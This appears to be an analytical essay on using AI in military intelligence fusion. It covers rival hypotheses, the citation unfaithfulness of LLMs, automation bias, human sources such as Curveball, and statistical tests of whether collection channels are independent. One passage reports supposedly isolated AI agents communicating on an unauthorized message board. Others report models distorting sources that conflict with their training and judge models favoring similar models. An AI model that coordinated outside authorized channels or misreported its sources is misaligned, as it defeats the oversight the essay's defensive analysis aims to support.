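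### When ambiguity is worth the space

Leaving out a hypothesis can reverse a decision. Suppose the commander estimates the cost of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Exercise | Attack | Feint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve stays | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Reserve moves to meet the attack | 1 | 0 | 10 |

With probabilities of 32% for an exercise, 25% for an attack and 43% for a feint, the expected loss is 2.5 if the commander leaves the reserve where it is and 4.6 if she moves it, so she should leave it. If the display omits the feint, the same evidence gives 56% for an exercise and 44% for an attack. The expected loss then appears to be 4.4 for staying and only 0.6 for moving, so she moves the reserve to where the enemy wants it if this is a feint.

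The full picture also lets her work out what a delay is worth. Suppose that watching the depots would reveal whether an attack is coming, but the reserve would then arrive late. If the attack is real, the late arrival means a loss of 4 instead of 0. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is better than deciding now. If the check takes so long that the reserve arrives too late to help, waiting gains nothing, and she has to decide with the ambiguity unresolved.

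Showing rival readings also clutters the display. A map of 200 objects with three readings of each would need 600 symbols. Chung and Wark describe an experiment by Omodei and colleagues in which people with more detailed information made worse decisions but thought they had done better. The explanation offered was that, under time pressure, they spent too much effort gathering information and too little on what mattered. Asking commanders whether they like a richer display is therefore a poor way to test it. Reducing clutter can also do harm. Chung and Wark point out that grouping objects and dividing search results into pages both leave the picture incomplete.

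The display should therefore keep rival readings visible only where they call for different actions. Two possible engine types for one parked truck can stay in the database. The three readings of the brigade should stay on the main screen until the commander has placed the reserve. After that, they should remain one click away in case later evidence gives her a reason to move the reserve. An air defense officer with two minutes to identify an aircraft has no time to compare three maps, and would do better with a blended icon and a short list of the evidence against the leading identification.

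## Access to raw sources and judgments made before the AI's answer

A display can show three interpretations of the brigade that all come from the same software. An analyst who works only from that display adds little, because she can't tell whether the hospital has surgeons or whether a summary left out the remark about operators who seemed to want to be overheard. Her judgment is much more independent of the software if she can open the raw reporting behind each claim and records her own view before seeing the machine's.

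### What opening the original requires

The software has to link each claim to its source separately. A single citation for "a hospital with surgeons near the border" would hide that the tents and the surgeons came from different reports. Each link should lead to the exact passage, part of the image or seconds of audio, since few analysts will search a forty-page document.

The agency also has to store what the link points to. Web posts disappear and vendors update translation programs, so the agency needs to archive both the original and the version the model read.

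The analyst then needs clearance and skill. She may be cleared for the assessment but not for the intercept behind it. If she doesn't know the language, the link will show her a machine translation, perhaps from the same program that turned "practice casualties" into "casualties". A linguist could check the meaning better by listening to the recording for two minutes.

### The US sourcing rules

The main American rule is Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which FAS's public list dates to January 22, 2015. In the types of report it covers, analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. ODNI counts confidence levels and alternative hypotheses among those parts, so a report that considers a feint as an alternative hypothesis should cite the sources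 for it too.

Each endnote should cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis, and include an identifier that lets readers find it. An analyst who has a liaison officer's report should cite that instead of an LLM's summary of it. Federal News Network reports that a supplement signed in December 2024 standardizes how agencies cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

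Other provisions help analysts less. Records of web posts, phone calls and chats usually have to be kept for only one year, so an analyst who wants to compare this year's exercise announcement with last year's may find the old one gone. In a crisis, an agency may issue a report without full sourcing if it reissues the report with sources within 30 days, by which time the commander will have placed the reserve.

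### How often the source supports the claim

LLMs often cite sources that don't support the claims attributed to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicked on a few links and saw relevant pages could easily conclude that the report was sound.

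Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. The table gives the share of cited claims that the source supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

This is a bad sign for fusion, which may draw on hundreds of reports.

The exact rates are uncertain. An LLM judged whether each source supported the claim, and it counted doubtful cases as unsupported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark with much higher accuracy, 78% to 94%, but also a 2026 benchmark on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Journalists who evaluated more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them, according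 to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. None of these figures comes from classified reporting, so an agency would have to measure its own rates.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where errors enter systems that divide work among several AI agents. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, while one that summarized all the results of a search together made them in 62%. These mistakes include missing citations as well as false statements. Hirsch and colleagues then gave raw passages, instead of other agents' notes, to the agent that writes the final report, and told it not to use uncited material. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%, so access to originals helps the software as well as the analyst.

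The most worrying errors for rival hypotheses occur when a source contradicts what the model has learned. In one test in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model accurately reported about 99% of documents that agreed with its existing knowledge but only 67% of those that conflicted with it. When the model reasoned step by step first, these figures fell to 42% and 10%, partly because it evaluated the documents instead of reporting what they said. If what a model has learned suggests an attack, it may distort a report of a feint, so an analyst with time to open only a few originals should start with the dissenting ones.

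Models sometimes cite documents they did not rely on. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that frontier models given noisy search results answered scientific questions mainly from their training. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 out of 1 for faithfulness to the documents it cited.

A model can also reverse a source's meaning. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes an AI-written report that claimed a real Chinese judgment had treated a family property arrangement as a gift contract. The judgment used the words "gift contract dispute" only to name the type of case, and the report had the court's reasoning backwards. A model could make the same mistake with a file headed "Attack preparations" whose author had concluded that there weren't any.

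### Reports that nobody cited

Even perfect citations show only what the software selected. ODNI tells analysts to avoid exhaustive source lists and doesn't allow optional references included only to show the scope of the research. Short lists suit busy readers, but readers couldn't tell from one that the notice of road closures had ranked sixtieth and gone unread.

ODNI's *ICD 203* says that analysts should identify critical gaps and draw on all relevant information available. To use all of it, they have to search the full holdings themselves. A good search starts from each hypothesis in turn. If the brigade is on exercise, for example, the railway may have changed its timetable, so the analyst could look for reports of a change. She should also search by keyword, date or place name, because repeating the model's query on the same index will return much the same reports. Saving the model's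 queries and the reports it retrieved but didn't cite would show her what it has already searched.

### Judging before seeing the answer

An analyst who has just read "attack likely" may search mainly for signs of an attack. Recording her own judgment first should reduce this effect, and a radiology experiment gives some idea of how much.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start were more likely to follow them whether the AI was right or wrong.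 Answering first took no measurable extra time.

Judging first didn't improve accuracy, though. The group that judged first was right on 90% of findings and the other group on 91%, while the AI alone was right on 94%. The eight who judged first kept their independence but made almost no use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's.

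That is a poor result for a clinic that wants one correct diagnosis. It matters less for fusion, where an analyst's first judgment is useful even if the analyst never revises it, as with an ACH matrix that an officer fills in separately. People who have just committed to an answer seem reluctant to change it, so someone other than the analyst should probably resolve any disagreement with the model.

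Other designs make people think first by showing the AI's answer only on request or after a delay, an approach called cognitive forcing. In the earlier experiments that Fogliato and colleagues review, these designs improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but people took longer to decide.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most answers, participants received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. They did so 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little, and fell to 16% for those with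 the most.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. Their training may explain these results, but the surveys took place three years apart and the cadets were volunteers.

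Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates the problem. Each cadet had five easy trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, far too many to include only cases where the AI disagreed with the cadet. Many "rejections" may therefore be cases where cadets kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it.

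Everyone in both aircraft studies answered before receiving advice. The studies therefore show how much advice influences people who have already made a judgment, but they don't test whether judging first reduces that influence. Judging first won't make an analyst independent of the model if she has read only the ten reports it ranked highest. She needs to search the holdings before recording her judgment.

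### What people get wrong

Raw reports can mislead readers who lack context. Martin notes that intelligence officers process information in ways their customers can't. A linguist who has listened to an enemy officer for months may know that he always boasts, while a commander reading a single intercept would not. Before the 2003 Iraq war, US policymakers received reporting that analysts had not properly vetted. A Pentagon policy office also reviewed raw reports itself and briefed senior officials on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the intelligence agencies doubted. The office preserved a dissenting reading, but later inquiries didn't support it. A raw report should therefore reach a commander with an analyst's note about the source.

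*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* surveyed nearly 1,900 national security officials from more than 40 countries and found that they were also overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence. However, the survey measured intuition rather than careful analysis, and an earlier study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts found that analysts were underconfident. An agency can find out whether its own analysts are overconfident or underconfident by recording their judgments before they see the AI's answer.

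Skills that people rarely use tend to fade. If a model always reads the intercepts first, an agency may eventually have few people who can interpret one unaided. Analysts could work a few cases each month without AI, which would keep them in practice and provide more unassisted judgments to compare with the model's.

### How many claims to check

Checking every claim is usually impossible. The air campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. If each target depended on ten claims and each check took five minutes, checking them all would take 35 analysts working eight hours a day.

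Sampling is a reasonable compromise. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the probability that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one,

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of claims that are wrong | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 23% | 12 |

The last row uses the error rate of the best model in Onweller and colleagues' test. Fifty-nine checks would take one analyst about five hours. If she catches only 80% of the errors she looks at, she would need 74 checks for the same assurance.

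If 59 checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%, but the unchecked claims may still include an error that matters. In an assessment with 400 claims, a sample of 59 has a 15% chance of including any particular claim, such as the one about surgeons at the border. Staff should check every claim that could change the decision and sample the rest. For the brigade, they would always open the reports on the hospital and the radio traffic. They could also sample more heavily from claims that combine several documents, where Hirsch and colleagues found many more mistakes.

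Models could help with the remaining claims. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six LLM judges checked 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a human reviewer settled the cases where they disagreed. The judges disagreed about factual support in 115 pairs, so a person who reviewed only those would check less than a fifth of the total. But *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) notes that judging support is hard even for strong models. Because models that make the same mistake will agree, the person should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

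Random checks are much less useful for finding omissions. If the model left 400 reports uncited, a random sample of 59 of them would miss the notice of road closures 85% of the time. A search for signs of an exercise would be much more likely to find it.

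## Human collection as a separate channel

Analysts can search only what someone has collected. Satellites and intercepts can locate the brigade near the border, but they rarely show why it is there. Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people, including agents whom a case officer recruits and meets in secret. An agent may know what his superiors intend, and what he sees and hears hasn't passed through the sensors and AI models that produce the rest of the intelligence.

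Suppose a supply clerk in the brigade tells his case officer that nobody has issued live ammunition. If the likelihood of this report is 0.9 under an exercise, 0.1 under an attack and 0.8 under a feint, the earlier probabilities of 32%, 25% and 43% become 44%, 4% and 52%. This one report nearly rules out an attack, but it hardly helps distinguish an exercise from a feint, because a clerk is unlikely to know his commander's purpose.

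Sometimes almost nobody knows the information that human collection seeks. The presidential WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study* of the failed intelligence on Iraq's weapons notes that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to end weapons programs. The commission thought doubts would have lingered even if an agency had reached one of those advisers.

### The case for more human sources

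In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. He says AI makes technical collection cheap for everyone, and anybody can already order commercial satellite images that show details about 30 centimeters across. Good images therefore give a country less of an advantage over its rivals, while a well-placed agent is still hard to get. He compares this with betting on horses, where statistical models made a few gamblers rich but stopped giving them an advantage once every serious bettor had one.

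This argument is about advantage over rivals, but the commander near the border needs to know what the brigade is doing whether or not other countries know it too.

His argument about disinformation is more relevant to fusion. Suppose an enemy hides each real phone call of intelligence value among ten convincing fakes, so that only 1 call in 11, or 9%, is real. An intercept reveals what was said but not whether the call was real. An agent may know that a call took place without knowing what anyone said. If the agent recognizes 90% of the real calls and wrongly accepts 10% of the fakes, a call he confirms has a 47% chance of being real, which is still below even but high enough to be useful to a staff.

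Mulligan says his article is about what agencies ought to do and makes few claims about current operations. He expects cameras, drones and pattern-recognition software to make secret meetings more dangerous, so human sources may become scarcer as they become more valuable.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer handled by German intelligence. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 of his reports, which described mobile factories for biological weapons. US intelligence had previously estimated that Iraq could have such weapons. Largely because of Curveball, it concluded with "high confidence" in its October 2002 estimate that Iraq did have them. Investigators found no mobile program after the invasion.

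The Germans questioned Curveball and passed on the results, but refused to let US intelligence officers debrief him. One American met him before the war, in May 2000, to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, but the check was inconclusive. The American noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.

The DIA's human intelligence service considered itself a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether the source known as Curveball was credible. The analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible, and it was. American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work. But an engineer who was lying could also describe a working design, so their confirmation didn't help show whether he was telling the truth.

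The 2002 estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, these were three people who had provided one report each. One later withdrew his. Another had links to an Iraqi exile group, and the DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. After the invasion, the CIA presented two captured trailers as probable mobile factories. Curveball looked at photographs and said that some components resembled those he had described, which amounted to using his word to support his own story. The trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

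Some CIA officers had doubts about Curveball in time. A division chief said a representative of the German service told him over lunch in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, and warned him that the service would deny saying so. At a meeting on December 19, another operations officer argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a particular site. The analyst responsible for the subject disagreed, and her view prevailed.

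The division chief also said he warned the CIA's deputy director, and then its director, George Tenet, before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations on February 5, 2003. Tenet and the deputy director denied this. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone warned Powell, and observed that the criticism seemed to grow milder in writing and as it moved up the chain of command.

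| Check | What it showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | He couldn't explain contradictions in his story | The CIA first questioned him in March 2004 |
| Satellite images | A wall blocked the route he said the trailers used | Analysts set this aside |
| Other sources | One recanted and one was a fabricator | Nobody recalled either report before the war |
| Employer, family and travel records | His office had fired him in 1995, and he was abroad during a 1998 accident he claimed to have seen | Investigators learned this after the invasion |

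The last check would have been difficult before the war because the United States had no embassy in Iraq. The images were available in 2001, but analysts speculated that the wall they showed was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. A separate channel had produced the right warning, but nothing required the analysts to lower their confidence in the source it contradicted.

The agencies also had no reliable way to show readers how many people a claim came from. This made double counting easy. The commission notes that daily reports on one topic look like confirmation even when they all come from one source.

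### Fabrication with AI

AI could make fabricators like Curveball harder to catch. Mulligan describes how an agent could run a model on his own computer, give it organization charts, names, his past reports and his case officer's usual questions, and have it invent plausible secrets to sell. The agent could also produce false photographs and documents, which once usually took an intelligence service's help. Mulligan thinks agents may already be doing this, but he gives no confirmed case.

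Analysts trusted Curveball because his account was detailed and consistent, and a language model can easily produce accounts that are both. Checks that don't depend on the source's story, such as travel records or another sensor, therefore matter more. Staff can also include doubt about a source when they calculate probabilities. If there is a 30% chance that the supply clerk would deny seeing ammunition whether or not he saw any, his report lowers the probability of an attack to 12% rather than 4%.

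### October 7

Commentators often attribute Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, to trusting technology over people. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, an Israeli author says that the security service Shin Bet struggled to recruit agents in Gaza, from which Israel had withdrawn in 2005. A reserve colonel adds that intelligence officers tend to value information from technology more than information from people. Jones and Geist Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, also criticize over-reliance on technical intelligence.

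According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the army handled Hamas's invasion plan, was surprised that serious people in some units thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and its culture. Sada El-Balad's *ليلة العمى*, relaying an Israeli investigation, reports that an important military warning system was also out of order from late the evening before the attack until about 5:30 a.m., an hour before it began.

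But the official inquiries don't mainly blame a shortage of information. A panel under another retired general, Sami Turgeman, concluded in November 2025 that the surprise "did not emerge from a vacuum or a lack of information", according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Numa's team had reached a similar preliminary view by July 2026. Israel had an early version of the invasion plan in 2018 and a detailed one, which it called "Jericho Wall", in May 2022.

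Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Hamas came close to carrying out the plan at least twice, in spring 2022 and spring 2023, and that neither Shin Bet nor military intelligence noticed at the time. The agencies had the plan but didn't know when Hamas's leaders meant to use it. A human source might have told them, but very few people knew the timing, so even a good network of agents might have missed it.

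Most senior officers treated the plan as a guide to building up Hamas's forces. Testimony to Numa's committee indicates that only two or three junior noncommissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. "Red teams" reexamined the army's assumptions in September 2023 and largely agreed with the prevailing view. The chief of staff said he hadn't heard of the plan until after the attack.

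The dissenters reached their judgment independently of their superiors, even though both groups were reading much the same material. More agents wouldn't have helped them be heard. They also look better in hindsight because nobody has published how many other junior officers gave warnings that proved wrong.

On the night before the attack, at least five warning signs arrived, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards and the movement of Hamas's military chief into an underground shelter. Ynet's *October 7* reports that officials explained each sign separately. Michigan Public (2025) reports, for example, that they dismissed the SIM cards because Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier. If each sign was three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night, one sign would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to 3%, but five independent signs would raise it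 to 71%. The figure would be lower if an exercise could have produced all five.

The causes are still disputed. Shin Bet's *Communiqué à la presse* (2025), a French translation of its findings, admits that the service could have prevented the massacre by acting differently. But Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence* (2025) reports that Shin Bet denied underestimating Hamas and pointed to government policies that let the group grow stronger. IDA partly blames civilian leaders for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza, which may help explain the thin coverage. The army's inquiries don't settle the political questions, and in March 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was refusing to allow a state commission of inquiry.

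### How the AI picture can capture the human channel

Agents mostly report on what case officers ask about, and case officers' questions come from tasking, the list of questions an agency sends to its collectors. Mulligan points out that a case officer who comes across valuable information on an unfamiliar subject may not recognize or report it unless someone has asked for it. If an AI system writes the questions from its leading hypothesis, the system influences what both the machines and the agents report.

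Suppose the fusion system favors an attack and has the case officer ask the supply clerk whether his unit is preparing for one. He would probably say yes whether the attack is real (probability 0.9) or a convincing feint (0.8). If we exclude the possibility of an exercise, his yes raises the probability of an attack only from 37% to 40%. If the case officer asks about live ammunition instead, a yes raises it to 72% and a no lowers it to 7%.

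Questions can also teach a dishonest source what to say. In *CURVEBALL Background* (Jacoby, 2005), the DIA's director told his superiors that the agency had passed on questions for Curveball and published the resulting reports. A CIA officer had noticed that Curveball's reporting improved significantly over time. Nobody has shown that the questions caused the improvement, but Curveball was seeking asylum and had an obvious reason to learn from them.

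The channel can lose its independence again when a model rewrites the agent's report. The agent may say, "The cook told me we leave on Friday, but nobody has packed." If the model is biased toward predicting an attack, it might shorten this to "departure expected Friday", removing the weak source and the sign that the unit may stay. The case officer should write and save the report before any model processes it, and analysts should be able to open that version.

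A model that vets agents by how well their reports fit the existing picture will rate an honest dissenter as unreliable and a fabricator whose reports match that picture as reliable. Curveball's analysts made the same mistake without AI. Mulligan suggests using AI to compare an agent's movements with his claims and to look for signs of lying in his face. These checks are more independent because they use evidence from outside the report.

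Lie-detection systems will still make mistakes. Mulligan cites one that identified liars with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects worse results in the field. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are lying and the system is right 80% of the time about both liars and honest agents. It would flag 40 liars and 190 honest agents, so dropping everyone it flagged would remove nearly a quarter of the network, most of them honest.

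### Questions reserved for rival hypotheses

One remedy is to reserve part of the tasking for hypotheses that the AI ranks lower. If a case officer can ask an agent ten questions at a meeting, the agency might reserve two for lower-ranked hypotheses, such as an exercise or a feint. Someone who hasn't seen the AI's ranking would write those two questions, choosing ones whose answers should differ between hypotheses. "What did your unit receive this week?" is better than "When do you attack?" because it doesn't reveal which answer the agency expects.

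Every meeting puts the agent at risk, and reserving two questions for unlikely hypotheses leaves less time for the likely one. Agencies should therefore reserve questions only for alternatives that would change a decision. The questions also have to suit the agent, since a clerk asked about strategy will probably guess.

It is unclear whether any agency has tried reserving some of its case officers' questions for rival hypotheses. Mulligan wants case officers to receive regularly updated questions about AI, but he doesn't propose reserving any for this purpose. Agencies keep their tasking secret, so one could already be doing it without any public record.

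## Testing whether channels are independent

If one AI system writes the questions for satellites, intercepts and human agents, all three channels may miss the same thing, even though they seem separate. An agency can look for such links by listing what its channels share, then testing whether they tend to be wrong in the same cases.

### What each pair of channels shares

An inventory compares two channels at a time. This one covers two invented channels that report on the brigade near the border.

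| Component | Channel A: satellite images | Channel B: intercepts | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Two satellites | Ground antennas | No |
| Preprocessing | Image-recognition software | Translation program | No |
| Base model | Model X | Model X, adapted | Yes |
| Prompts | Operations staff's template | Same template | Yes |
| Vendor | Company 1 | Company 2 | No |
| Network | Headquarters network | Same network | Yes |
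| Staff | One captain reviews the drafts | Same captain | Yes |
| Tasking | Questions about an attack | Same questions | Yes |

Although these channels come from two vendors, they are less separate than they look because company 2 adapted company 1's model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly warns its risk analysts that plant equipment from different manufacturers may have the same design. Even equipment of different designs can share a small part, such as the packing that failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998. In an intelligence channel, the small part might be a list of place names that both the image software and the translation program use.

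Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several components to it. If a translation program turns "practice casualties" into "casualties" in two channels, the mistake is the root cause and their shared program is the coupling factor. Correcting the mistake fixes this one phrase. Giving one channel a different program also gives some protection against mistranslations nobody has found yet.

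An inventory of what the channels share will probably be incomplete. On the leaderboard with the most information about each model, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, sharing a base architecture raised their rate of agreement by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by about 7. But all the features in their regression together explained only 34% of the variation in this rate across pairs of models.

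Channels that are separate on paper may still communicate in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. An agency therefore has to check that its channels are separate instead of assuming it.

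### What a common cause does to joint failures

The inventory doesn't show how often a shared component makes both channels fail. Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup pumps, and one of their simplest tools is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. A fraction β (beta) of each channel's failures comes from common causes and strikes both channels, and the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability q, then approximately

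P(both fail) = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²

Suppose each channel misreads 5% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of cases. If β is 0.2, there are two parts to add:

- Common causes make both fail in 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1% of cases.
- Separate failures coincide in (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0016, or 0.16% of cases.

The total is 1.16%, more than four times what independence predicts.

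| β | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.50% |

If channels fail independently, adding a third makes total failure 20 times rarer. With β at 0.2, adding a third reduces the rate only from 1.16% to 1.01%, because a common cause still makes every channel fail in 1% of cases.

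Real common causes don't always strike every channel. Turkmen and colleagues derive their minimum error rate for an unlimited number of channels from a more gradual model, in which a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question, affects all the channels and each also has its own random error. If r is the share of the variation that comes from the hidden factor, the minimum is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) ÷ √r)

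where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two channels to fail together in 1.16% of cases, r has to be about 0.48, which gives a minimum failure rate of about 0.9%. The beta-factor model gives 1%, so here the crude model is good enough.

A lower β isn't always better, because β can rise even when both channels improve. Suppose each channel eliminates most of its separate mistakes, cutting its failure rate from 5% to 2%, but common causes still make both fail 1% of the time. β then rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Staff should therefore report the joint failure rate along with β.

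### Where the value of β comes from

Engineers set β by expert judgment, by a checklist or from operating data. Humphreys's 1987 checklist grades eight factors, including separation, similarity, training and procedures. The worst grade on every factor gives a β of 0.30, and the best gives about 0.001. Procedures carry more weight than separation, which is a warning for an agency that buys two models but has one office write all the prompts.

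The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions and gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that many of its questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

An agency shouldn't borrow these values for LLMs. When failures are rare, β is close to the error correlation ρ, which is 0.19 in the example above. Measured correlations between LLMs are often above 0.4, higher than either checklist allows.

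That leaves the agency's own data. Suppose two channels answer 400 questions, each gets 20 wrong, and both are wrong on 5 of the same ones. When A fails, B also fails 25% of the time, but some of those joint failures are coincidences. Solving

β + (1 − β)² × 0.05 = 0.25

gives a β of about 0.22. Five joint failures are very few, though. The 95% confidence interval for the 25% runs from about 9% to 49%.

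With three or more channels, staff also need to know how many fail at once. The NRC's plant models use alpha factors, which are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If at least one of three channels fails on 50 questions, with exactly one failing on 40, two on 7 and all three on 3, the alpha factors are 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06. In 7 of the 10 shared failures, one channel was still right, so keeping its answer would have been worthwhile. According to the NRC, such models have largely replaced the older beta-factor model in plant studies. But an agency will usually have little data on common causes, and the NRC says the beta-factor model may still be useful in that case.

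### Past questions and accuracy-adjusted similarity

Staff can collect data on joint failures by giving the channels old questions whose answers are now known. Each channel should receive only the reports that existed at the time, and save its probabilities before anyone compares them.

The correct answers used to score the channels should come from events, not from another model. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model underrates models more accurate than itself, because it can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that all nine judge models tested favored models that make similar mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that resembles both channels could therefore hide the errors the test is meant to detect.

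Accurate channels agree on most questions anyway. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

k = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which both channels are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are the channels' accuracies. If two channels are each right 90% of the time, the expected share for independent channels is 82%. An observed share of 90% then gives k = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If two channels are each right 60% of the time, the expected share is 52%, and an observed share of 73% also gives a k of 0.44. The second pair agrees less often, but its errors overlap just as much after correcting for accuracy.

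Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If the brigade is on exercise, and one channel predicts an attack while the other predicts a feint, both are wrong, but their disagreement at least warns the staff. Goel and colleagues therefore propose Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which uses the probability each model gives every option:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
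2. Find each model's average probability for the correct option, p₁ and p₂. If there are m options, the expected agreement is p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (m − 1).
3. Put both into the formula for k.

Suppose one model gives 20% to an exercise, 50% to an attack and 30% to a feint on one question about the brigade, and the other gives 30%, 60% and 10%. Their agreement on that question is 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.39. Now suppose that over many such questions, each model gives the correct option 70% on average, and their observed agreement is 0.67. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.045 = 0.535, so CAPA is 0.135 ÷ 0.465, or about 0.29. A CAPA of zero would mean that they agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy.

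An agency should compute both measures. CAPA shows how likely the channels are to mislead the staff in the same direction. Error consistency also counts cases in which one bad record, such as the wrongly merged hospital, leads two channels to different wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their preliminary analysis suggests that hard questions don't explain the trend, and that changing architecture may not prevent it. They used multiple-choice questions because measuring similarity between free-text answers is still unreliable. An agency could ask each channel for probabilities of an exercise, an attack and a feint, and compare them using CAPA, but the scores wouldn't show whether the written assessments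 shared a mistake in their reasoning.

### Planting errors and removing sources

Past questions can show that two channels fail together, but not why. Planting an error helps staff find out whether and where information passes between them. In a copy of the database, staff add a false intercept to channel B alone, in which a driver with an invented nickname mentions ammunition leaving a depot. They then run both channels several times with the intercept and several times without it, because an LLM's answers vary from run to run. If channel A's probability of an attack also rises when the intercept is present, or the nickname appears in its notes, information is crossing between the channels. Staff can check the saved search results, merged records and summaries for the first place the nickname appears.

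Testers can also plant an error, such as a mistranslated phrase, in a step the channels share and count how many channels accept it. A channel that rejects the phrase because it conflicts with the channel's images still provides some protection against such errors.

The test copy of the fusion system needs its own network, so that no commander acts on a planted report and no live model stores it. Officers who work in a channel should know that such tests happen but not when. If a planted report doesn't leak from one channel to another, that rules out a leak only by the route tested. Planting a false intercept won't reveal, for example, that both channels use the same outdated map.

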